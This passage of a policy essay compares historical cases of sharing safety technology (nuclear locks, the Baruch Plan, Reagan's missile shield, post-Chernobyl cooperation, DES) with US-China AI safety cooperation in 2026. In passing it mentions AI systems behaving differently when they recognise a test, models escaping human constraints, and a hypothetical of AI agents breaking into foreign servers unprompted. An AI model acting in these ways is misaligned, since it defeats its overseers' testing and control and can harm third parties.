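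Still, four cases are very few. If a yes-or-no explanation had an even chance of matching each decision by luck, it would have one chance in 16 of matching all four. With a dozen independent explanations of this kind, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one matched all four by luck. All four decisions also came from one government, which may have had habits that others lack.

China is the hardest case for Ding's thesis. Agnew wanted to give China the locks and Hecker wanted to cooperate on weapon safety, so at least some American experts had enough trust to go ahead, but officials stopped them. Hecker and his colleagues also lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapon scientists because of the State Department's narrow programme. The government's reluctance to share was therefore partly the cause of the weak ties, so weak ties cannot fully explain that reluctance.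 The case is still consistent with Ding's thesis if trust between experts is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a complex technique.

Another difficulty is that complex locks require more tacit knowledge than simple ones and also reveal more about the warhead. The officials whose views Sanger and Broad report feared revealing too much, and did not complain that the locks would be hard to teach. A more straightforward explanation of the refusals is that these officials valued the secrets more than the safety. Separating the two explanations would require a technique that is hard to teach but reveals nothing important, and none of the four cases provides one.

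The gap in knowledge between the country sharing a technique and the country receiving it may also matter. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so China could have learned much more about weapons from an American explanation of warhead safety than Russia did. Hecker warned in 2004 that China would have more to learn from cooperation than Russia did. This would explain why the United States was more open with its strongest nuclear rival than with two weaker ones.

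The law was less of an obstacle to sharing PALs than officials claimed. The non-proliferation treaty forbids the countries it recognises as nuclear powers to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is not a recognised power, so the lawyers had an argument against helping it. But China is recognised, because it tested a bomb before 1967, and the ban does not cover help between recognised powers. American secrecy rules were a more plausible obstacle, though the government can declassify information when it wants to, as it did for Russia. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, mentions a friend who in 1999 urged the government to declassify basic information about PALs because of a coup in Pakistan. If even the basics were still secret, a simple technique was harder to share than Ding's thesis implies.

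American help to France shows how far a willing government could go. In the early 1970s, American scientists helped the French improve their warheads without having to hand over any drawings. They used "negative guidance", also called "20 questions", in which the French described their plans and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. This method can convey a lot, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one design from about a million. But the country asking has to reveal its own plans, which Pakistan was very unlikely to do. The French case is equally consistent with Ding's explanation, because the scientists trusted each other, and with a political one, because France was an ally.

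Politics also explains the timing better than technology does. The Cox report ended the exchanges with China in 1999, though the locks had not become more complex. In 1994 the Russians could still build dangerous weapons, but the United States no longer treated them as its main enemy and feared what might happen if it did not help. How each country deployed its weapons also supports the political explanation. Soviet and Russian missiles stood ready to fire at the United States, so Americans gained a good deal from making an unauthorised launch less likely. They had less to gain from locks on Chinese warheads that sat in storage.

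Russia's dealings with China could provide a test case in which the United States wasn't the country sharing locks. Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had given China advanced locks by 1994, though nobody has said what kind they might have been. The two countries' weapons institutes had resumed contact only in 1992, after a break of more than 30 years, so if they were right, Russia shared a complex technique without much time to build trust.

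### How far the parallel with AI goes

The history partly supports RAND's advice that American and Chinese AI experts should get to know each other before their countries need to cooperate. By 1994, American and Russian scientists had known each other for six years, and nobody could have built those relationships during an emergency. Yet the Chinese exchanges show that a political scandal can end such ties within months.

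The parallel with AI control is weaker on capability spillover. A lock limits what people can do with a bomb and does not make the explosion bigger. Its military benefit is indirect, since it lets an army spread its weapons more widely. American officials still refused to share locks with China, and they would have more reason to hesitate over a control technique that also made Chinese AI more useful.

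The recipients of nuclear help also had the bomb already. By 1962 the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and it was going to keep them with or without locks. China and Pakistan had tested weapons before the debates about helping them. Sharing a lock could affect how these countries stored and deployed their weapons, but not whether they had any. No country yet has an AI system far more capable than people, so sharing a control technique might also affect whether a rival builds one.

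Finally, a PAL protects a weapon from people. A warhead does not look for ways around its lock, and engineers can test the lock and rely on the warhead to behave the same way afterwards. An AI system, by contrast, may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its successor may need different safeguards. One speech in Ann Arbor may have been enough for a simple lock, but a rival trying to control advanced AI would probably have to stay in contact with the people who developed the technique.

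## Other technology races

The decisions about nuclear locks all came from one government and concerned one kind of weapon. Four other cases cover a wider range of technologies and had different results. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union would not agree. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan offered to share a missile shield, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe him. That year, countries on both sides of the Cold War promised to warn each other of reactor accidents. In the 1970s, American cryptographers published a strong cipher but hid the reasons for its strength. The cases can be compared by who knew what, what one side offered, what the other side believed, and what happened.

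### Atomic energy in 1946

Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, but its scientific leaders did not expect that to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime research, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up with America and Britain within four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Spies inside the bomb project were already helping the Soviet Union catch up.

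Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his government's offer to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and bring uranium supplies under its control. It would license harmless activities, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. The United States would hand over its knowledge and its bombs in stages:

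1. During the talks, it would reveal only what other countries needed to understand the plan.
2. After countries had ratified a treaty and created the authority, it would reveal what the authority needed to do its work.
3. Once the controls were working and punishments were in place, it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Baruch also insisted that no great power could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

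Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. A telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, signed by Smith (1946), quotes his call for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while America still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

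Soviet leaders believed the American plan was meant to preserve America's nuclear monopoly, and their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said so publicly. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own files, suggests they had little interest in any agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but under the Security Council, where he had a veto. In December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Gromyko said forty years later that he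 was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

Congress passed the McMahon Act, which from August 1946 barred the US government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, calls this strategy "develop and deny" and says the United States applied it to all nuclear technology until 1954. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain did so in 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation on weapons with Britain only in 1958, when Britain already had a hydrogen bomb and needed the help less.

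*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that most writers treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One of these works concludes that rivals will never consider a plan fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Another, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), attributes the plan's failure partly to excessive secrecy, along with growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American report on which Baruch based his proposals relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. That milder approach might have offended Moscow less, but if Gromyko was right about Stalin, it would have failed too.

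The knowledge was also hard to separate from military advantage. Enrichment plants increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The same technology can produce fuel for most nuclear power stations or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Baruch told the commission that the public overestimated "denaturing", a proposed way to make nuclear fuel unusable in weapons. He also admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was "not hard and fast".

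Training methods that make an AI system both more controllable and more useful raise the same difficulty. AI also resembles atomic energy in 1946 in that the leader's advantage may be short-lived and its rival is already working hard to catch up. But AI would be harder to inspect. As Acton explains, the amount of uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the amount that leaves it, so inspectors can look for theft by weighing and measuring. That method wouldn't detect the theft of an AI model, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

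### Reagan's missile shield

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research ways of shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. American scientists were ahead in some of the technology, but nobody had a working system. Reagan soon began telling his advisers he wanted to share the technology. History News Network's *What the Left and Right Still Get Wrong About Ronald Reagan* quotes minutes from February 1986 in which he suggested that the United Nations might use the shield against anyone who threatened a nuclear attack. He said much the same in private as he did to the Soviets, which is good evidence that he meant it.

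To see why sharing mattered, suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads. A strikes first, firing all its warheads at B's, and each one that arrives has a 90 per cent chance of destroying one of B's. B then fires whatever it has left. A shield stops nine warheads in ten. These numbers are invented, and the shield is far better than any that existed.

| Who has a shield | B's warheads left after A's attack | B's warheads that reach A |
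|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 910 | 91 |

If only one of two rivals has a missile shield, it can attack and expect little retaliation. If both have one, attacking is nearly as dangerous for the attacker as it was before either had one. So Reagan had a point when he said at Reykjavik that a technology everyone could use "would be a threat to no one". But Gorbachev also had a strong reason to worry about what would happen if America built the shield and didn't share it.

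According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986 and proposed a treaty that would commit America to share the benefits of missile defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He recalled that America had offered to give up the atomic bomb after the Second World War, when no other country had one. Gorbachev moved on to his next question, but later said that he could not take the promise seriously, because America would not even supply his country with oil drilling equipment or milk factories. He said that sharing advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution, and it would not happen". Reagan replied that he would abandon the missile defence project himself if he thought America would not share the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

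Reagan tried again the next morning, saying that America would share its research "out of our own self-interest", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Self-interest is also the main argument for sharing AI safety techniques. Gorbachev was apparently unmoved. Reagan told advisers at another meeting that Gorbachev had said he would not share such a system if he had it, according to the State Department. If Gorbachev would have kept the technology himself, he was unlikely to believe that Reagan would share it.

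Gorbachev's doubts were reasonable, because much of the American government shared them. A few months before the summit, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* described an official study of a proposal for joint control of a space-based shield. The study found that joint control might let the Soviets secretly disable the shield or learn how to defeat it. Officials had also drawn up criteria for any sharing plan. It had to show credibly that America did not seek superiority, but also comply with the American technology-transfer policy that Gorbachev was complaining about. In September 1987, Reagan suggested that the two countries exchange all their information once they were ready to deploy. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, answered, "I don't believe that we could ever do that."

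Disbelief was probably not the only reason the offer failed. Gorbachev said that his country did not intend to build a shield and would respond to an American one in some other way, so sharing was worth less to him than Reagan supposed. *The strategic offense initiative* (Westwick, 2008) argues that historians have paid too little attention to Soviet fears that America could use weapons in space to attack, though a physicist in Gorbachev's delegation thought that striking the ground from space would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost. The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that missile defence research stay in the laboratory (Los Angeles Times, *Reagan's Parting Shot*).

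A Chinese leader could make Gorbachev's argument today, citing computer chips instead of milk factories. The argument would be somewhat weaker, since a country can withhold chips and still share safety techniques. But a promise to share a future solution to the control problem would have the same weakness as Reagan's, because nobody has the solution yet and a later government would have to keep the promise. Reagan made his with just over two years left in office.

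### Nuclear reactors after Chernobyl

Fifteen days before the Reykjavik summit, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, including the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents. They were responding to the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April.

Some Soviet engineers had known for years about one probable cause of the Chernobyl explosion. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons, but the rods at Chernobyl had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the power there briefly rose. Engineers had seen this happen in 1983 at another Soviet plant, in Lithuania, but nobody made sure the operators at Chernobyl understood it. When they pressed the emergency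 shutdown button, the descending rods probably helped cause the explosion.

The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986, after radiation had set off alarms at a power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Under the notification convention adopted later that year, a country must quickly report any reactor accident whose radiation may affect another country, and give its neighbours the facts they need to protect themselves. The assistance convention sets out how a country can request and receive help. Neither convention requires a country to explain how its reactors work. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

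Power companies exchanged far more than governments did. In May 1989, operators from both blocs met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members report equipment failures and mistakes so that other plants can check for the same problems. They also compare performance figures and send experts to plants that ask for help. Teams of engineers visit plants in other countries, watch the staff at work and suggest improvements to managers. These visits can pass on tacit knowledge that is hard to put in a written report. WANO keeps the findings confidential, which makes it easier for managers to admit mistakes.

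Nuclear plant operators had little to lose by sharing safety advice. A Ukrainian power station does not compete for customers with one in Georgia or Japan, and advice on training a control-room crew reveals almost nothing about how to build a bomb. Operators also shared a strong interest in preventing accidents anywhere, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power in a November 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its reactors, although none of them had anything to do with the accident.

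The need for cooperation on nuclear safety had been recognized before Chernobyl. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American companies set up an institute to review each other's plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and giving help in 1984 and 1985, which is partly why governments could agree on the conventions within five months of Chernobyl. But the Soviet Union had kept its reactor accidents secret, and an American accident gave it no reason to stop. Chernobyl gave it a reason because foreigners could measure the radiation themselves, and Soviet silence made them more suspicious. Gorbachev was also beginning to allow more openness, so a similar accident ten years earlier might have changed less.

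Openness about nuclear safety had limits even after Chernobyl. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account of the accident, but they blamed the operators much more than the reactor's design. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers did not correct this until 1992. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) can recommend improvements but cannot close a plant. The Japanese company that ran Fukushima was a WANO member when a tsunami wrecked three reactors there in 2011.

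AI companies would find it harder than nuclear operators did to set up a body like WANO, because they compete for the same customers around the world and a full account of an accident might reveal how a product works. But like nuclear operators, they could all suffer from a public backlash after one company's accident. And as with the Soviet reactor designers, the people who build an AI system may know about a flaw that its operators do not.

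### A strong cipher without an explanation

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM developed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, gave IBM technical advice. The government published the whole cipher, so anyone could study it, but did not publish the reasons for its design.

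*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally explained the design. Coppersmith was on the IBM team, so he had an interest in defending the design, but other researchers had already noticed several of its rules.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using a secret key of 56 bits (ones and zeros). In each round, eight tables replace short groups of bits with others. By 1974, IBM's team knew of a powerful attack on ciphers of this kind, now called differential cryptanalysis. It works roughly like this:

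1. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits.
2. The machine combines the same key with both messages, so the key drops out when the attacker compares them, just as adding 17 to two numbers leaves the difference between them unchanged.
3. Each table turns one difference into another. If some results are much more common than others, the attacker can predict a likely trail of differences through the rounds.
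4. When the encrypted messages fit the predicted trail, the attacker can deduce parts of the key. After enough pairs of messages, the attacker can find all of it.

IBM chose the tables to make such trails unlikely. For any input difference, a table could produce a particular output difference at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced each trail to pass through many tables. A trail through 20 tables would therefore survive at most about once in a trillion tries. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their version of the attack, they estimated that breaking the full cipher would take about 160 trillion chosen messages. The attack was impractical because the target's own machine would have to encrypt them all.

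Coppersmith says that after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its DES design secret. Publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that IBM's team kept quiet about the attack for 18 years.

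Anyone who used DES, including a foreign bank or government, therefore got the protection without the knowledge behind it, but people who designed their own ciphers did not get that protection. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed the FEAL cipher, and outside researchers broke versions of it with differential methods between 1988 and 1990. NTT's designers might have avoided the weakness if IBM had published what it knew in 1974. Japan was an American ally, so the secrecy hurt allies as well as rivals.

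Secrecy also made people suspicious. Many thought the unexplained tables hid a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read their messages. They were wrong about the tables but had some reason to be wary. The NSA had pressed for a shorter key, and by 1998 a specially built machine could find a 56-bit key in less than three days by trying keys one after another. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the agency had put a back door in a later standard for generating random numbers.

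The American government became more willing to help others protect their communications. It classified the most advanced methods until the 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). By the mid-1990s, the NSA was helping private companies secure their networks, although the targets of American spying could use the same protection. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) attributes this to changes in communications and in the military's role after the Cold War. The government held an open competition to replace DES, in which rival teams published their designs and attacked each other's. A Belgian pair won in 2000. Because the designers had explained their choices, users had less need to trust the NSA.

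An AI laboratory could follow the example of DES by giving a rival a finished safeguard, such as a trained monitor, without explaining how it found the weaknesses that the safeguard covers. Acton notes that American and French plants similarly enrich uranium with European centrifuges whose classified design their operators are not allowed to learn. A bank could use DES unchanged, but a safeguard built for one AI model may need a lot of work before it protects another. A rival that did not know the reasons for the safeguard's design would be in NTT's position whenever it built something new. The rival might also refuse to install a monitor that a foreign laboratory would not explain.

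### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on three features that might explain their results.

| Case | Was the knowledge separable from advantage? | Was the offer believable? | Did a disaster come first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | No | No | Two cities destroyed, but deliberately | No agreement |
| Missile defence, 1986 | Only if both sides had it | No | No | No agreement |
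| Reactor safety, 1986–1989 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Lasting exchange |
| Encryption, 1970s | Yes, while the reasons stayed secret | Partly | No | Wide use, with suspicion |

A disaster was neither necessary nor enough for cooperation. Cryptographers shared DES without one, while the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not produce agreement on atomic energy and may have made the bomb more attractive to Stalin. A disaster probably helps most when a country is hiding a problem that others would help to solve, as the Soviet Union was before Chernobyl. Engineers could contain the Chernobyl reactor and hold conferences about it afterwards, but a loss of control over AI might leave nobody in a position to learn from it. Governments would have to learn from a smaller AI accident that people managed to stop.

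Separability fits the results better. The two kinds of knowledge that spread gave the recipient little military advantage, as with the simple idea of a nuclear lock that American officials described in 1962. General distrust between the superpowers cannot explain both results from 1986, because the leaders were the same and Gorbachev's government accepted the accident conventions only about two weeks before he dismissed Reagan's promise.

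Separability is one possible explanation, but the terms of the offers are another. Baruch and Reagan both wanted a large concession first, in return for a promise to hand something over later. Stalin would have had to accept foreign control of his atomic programme, and Gorbachev would have had to accept looser limits on missile defence. Users of DES got the cipher at once and gave up nothing for it. Members of WANO had to admit their mistakes, but they received other companies' reports in return from the start. The offers in 1946 and 1986 may have failed because they were bargains based on promises, and even easily separable knowledge might have fared badly on the same terms. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but under either one, giving a rival a modest AI safety technique now is more likely to work than promising a complete solution later.

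### The cases nobody knows about

Historians can easily find a convention or a published cipher, but they may never hear about a technique that its owner kept secret, so the known cases can overstate how often governments share. Suppose governments develop 100 safety techniques, share 20 and withhold 80. If historians learn of every shared technique but only one in eight of the withheld ones, they will find 20 cases of sharing and 10 of secrecy. Sharing will seem to happen two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is one-fifth.

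Secrets also tend to come out after outsiders have rediscovered them. IBM's team explained DES only after others had discovered the attack independently. British intelligence worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet, by the early 1970s, but disclosed this only in 1997, long after academics had reinvented them. If nobody else had found these methods, they might still be secret. The known cases therefore make it seem that outsiders usually rediscover what governments hide, and anyone who concludes that withholding AI techniques is pointless may be relying on this biased sample.

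The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Governments sometimes share safety techniques in secret, as the United States did when it helped France with its warheads, and secret help that prevented an accident would leave little trace. The failed offers of 1946 and 1986 are well known partly because world leaders made them in person or through the United Nations. There is no comparable record of offers that officials considered but never made. The flaw in the Soviet control rods might also have stayed secret for decades if the reactor had not exploded.

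## How governments and laboratories treat safety knowledge now

A government can describe loss of control over AI as a danger to everyone without telling its rivals how to prevent it, and developers can ignore safety techniques that anyone may download. By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for accidents, but neither had announced giving the other a safety technique. Meanwhile, several Chinese companies had started publishing kinds of safety work they had rarely published before.

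### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by a machine. Each could keep the agreement without learning anything from the other, and neither offered to show how its command systems worked.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Trump administration and China discussed AI in September 2026 during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. This was the first AI dialogue within those trade talks, although Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

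Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely. Both provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House text uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese text and the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still call it AI.

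Governments can use an incident channel without sharing any safety techniques. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into servers in Shenzhen without being told to. The US government could use the channel to tell the Chinese government that no official had ordered the attack and that the company was trying to stop it. That would make retaliation less likely, which matters because mistaken attribution is one way an accident could spread. But China would learn nothing about how to stop its own AI agents from doing the same thing. The conventions that governments adopted after Chernobyl had the same limit.

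The two governments could choose to share more through the channel, such as which safeguards had failed. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would tell the other. If the governments don't settle this beforehand, officials will have to decide during an emergency, when they have the most reason to keep quiet.

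Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Officials had planned AI safety talks alongside the summit. In the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) found one line about the talks in China's official account, a call for the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" and prevent security risks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details.

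The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders agreed AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". That is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Thorbecke calls it "the lowest imaginable bar". It would also do little about a loss of control that began in a company's data centre and involved no military action.

### How each government describes the danger

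Chinese officials now speak about loss of control more plainly than American ones. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang Yi says both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control and should discuss rules that apply worldwide. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, explicitly adds loss of control to the risks it lists, according to Thorbecke. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said no company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone.

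Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

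These statements are easy to make, and "human control" can mean several things. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, finds that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and AI outputs. An official could call for human control while mainly worrying about a chatbot that criticises the party. The Qiushi essay is harder to read that way, since a model that escapes its constraints is a different problem from one that expresses a banned opinion. Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, but she thinks a party so concerned with control has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten its own.

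Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Berkowitz reports that Trump has described beating China as what matters most in AI. His government still agreed to the incident channel, so it accepts that some accidents could concern both countries. But it has not said publicly that it would be an American problem if China lost control of an AI system.

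Judging by official statements, the more worried government has fewer safety techniques to share. In the United States, the most worried people often work at the companies that hold the techniques. Amodei, for example, wants both governments to coordinate on safety. These companies can publish their methods without a treaty, but they can't make promises on behalf of the American government.

### Suspicion on both sides

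American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Distillation can transfer much of the original model's skill at mathematics or programming, but it does not give the developer the monitors or internal tests that the owner uses to control the original.

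The United States has responded with more restrictions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, describes a crackdown on distillation that, together with export controls, may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, says that $10 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips still reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, and mentions a new Commerce Department rule on remote access to American AI technology. An official who reads such reports may conclude that China already takes what it wants and doesn't need to be given anything.

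Chinese developers see these restrictions as containment. The people Asia Society spoke to complained less about tariffs than about export controls and the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The gesture they most wanted from Washington was removing Chinese companies from the list. Several also argued that chip restrictions make AI less safe by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing.

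That argument suits the people making it, but it is partly plausible. Testing an agent properly means running it through long tasks many times, which uses chips that could be serving customers. But a laboratory that gets more chips could use all of them for a bigger model, and American companies with far more computing power do not all test thoroughly. Some safety work, such as writing down what a model did in a test, also needs little or no computing power.

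China may introduce restrictions of its own. Li (2026) reports in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Controls on weights could hinder American safety research, which often uses Chinese open models because anyone can retrain them and examine their internal workings. Chen and colleagues, for instance, developed some of their methods on Alibaba's Qwen models.

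Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice for the United States between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. Bargaining could help safety cooperation, since the AI dialogue already takes place within trade talks. Washington could, for example, offer to remove a company from the Entity List in return for an exchange of incident reports. But bargaining would also tie safety to trade, so either country could suspend the AI dialogue in protest over tariffs or soybeans.

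### What laboratories publish and what they keep back

Leading American laboratories publish a good deal about safety. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks by December 2025. Most of the policies specify which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping to build biological weapons or copying itself without permission, and what the company will do if a model comes close to having them. The list includes South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42 but no Chinese company. American companies also publish research papers and system cards, documents that describe a model and its safety test results.

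Laboratories usually withhold their best models' weights, most of their training data and details of their internal monitoring. Outside testers often see more than the public but can't always report it. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the terms companies set for testers. Some companies let testers publish freely about a model after its release, provided they tested the released version. A confidentiality agreement usually covers tests done before release, so testers need permission to publish their findings. OpenAI had the final say over which findings went into its system cards. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that four outside groups would publish independently, although it can still remove confidential information and ask for delays.

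Rivals learn only from the safety information that developers make public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which examined 13 organisations, finds that developers increasingly share information privately and that new laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Private sharing is useful because governments need to know about some dangers that companies shouldn't publicise. But if an American company told the US government more about an accident than before and published less, Chinese developers could end up knowing less.

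Chinese companies have tended to publish their models but say little about how they tested them. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them. Much of the published Chinese work on testing comes from other organisations. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, runs a public platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

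State-linked testers are less open. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT put one model in the safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk, so it must have rated the other two as higher risk. CAICT has found serious problems in several rounds of tests but anonymised most of the results. A company can still learn its own score privately, but the anonymised results don't show its customers or foreign researchers which models did badly.

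Researchers also exchange knowledge by working together. The high rate of American-Chinese collaboration that Bucknall and colleagues found is not specific to safety. A joint paper also doesn't necessarily mean that a technique reached a Chinese laboratory. Its authors may have worked at the same American university, or studied a small public model with methods that neither country's leading companies use. Co-authorship is better evidence that some researchers have the personal ties through which tacit knowledge could pass.

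### What the law allows

American export law restricts private sharing much more than publication. It generally does not control information that is already public or that comes from basic research intended for publication. But a company may need a licence to send unpublished technical information to an organisation on the Entity List, even if the information has no obvious military use.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. If an American laboratory posts the training code for a safety method on its website, Zhipu's engineers can download it like anyone else, but emailing the code to Zhipu alone, without publishing it, could break the law. The same problem can arise inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can legally count as exporting it.

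These rules make selective sharing harder, because they encourage a laboratory to share a technique with everyone or nobody. Some techniques, such as tests for dangerous abilities, may be suitable for one careful recipient but not for publication. To share those, a laboratory would need a licence and would have to explain to officials why a rival should get American technology. A company may not apply if it has nothing to gain commercially.

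Restrictions on remote access could also make joint testing difficult. A Chinese institute testing its monitor on an American model would have to use the model over the internet or send people to the company's offices. Research-security rules also discourage collaboration. Academics with American government grants have to disclose their foreign ties, and even a permitted collaboration can bring paperwork and suspicion. None of this forbids an American and a Chinese professor from writing a paper together about honesty in language models, but they may choose partners from countries that cause less trouble.

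A government could write a narrow exemption for safety tests, incident reports and verification methods without relaxing chip controls.

### The 857 models

An analysis of 857 AI models is the best-known evidence on whether Chinese developers use safety knowledge. Thorbecke cites it for the claim that developers released only 3.6 per cent of their models with a safety report. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) traces the figure through Reuters to SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. SemiAnalysis examined models released from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

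| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
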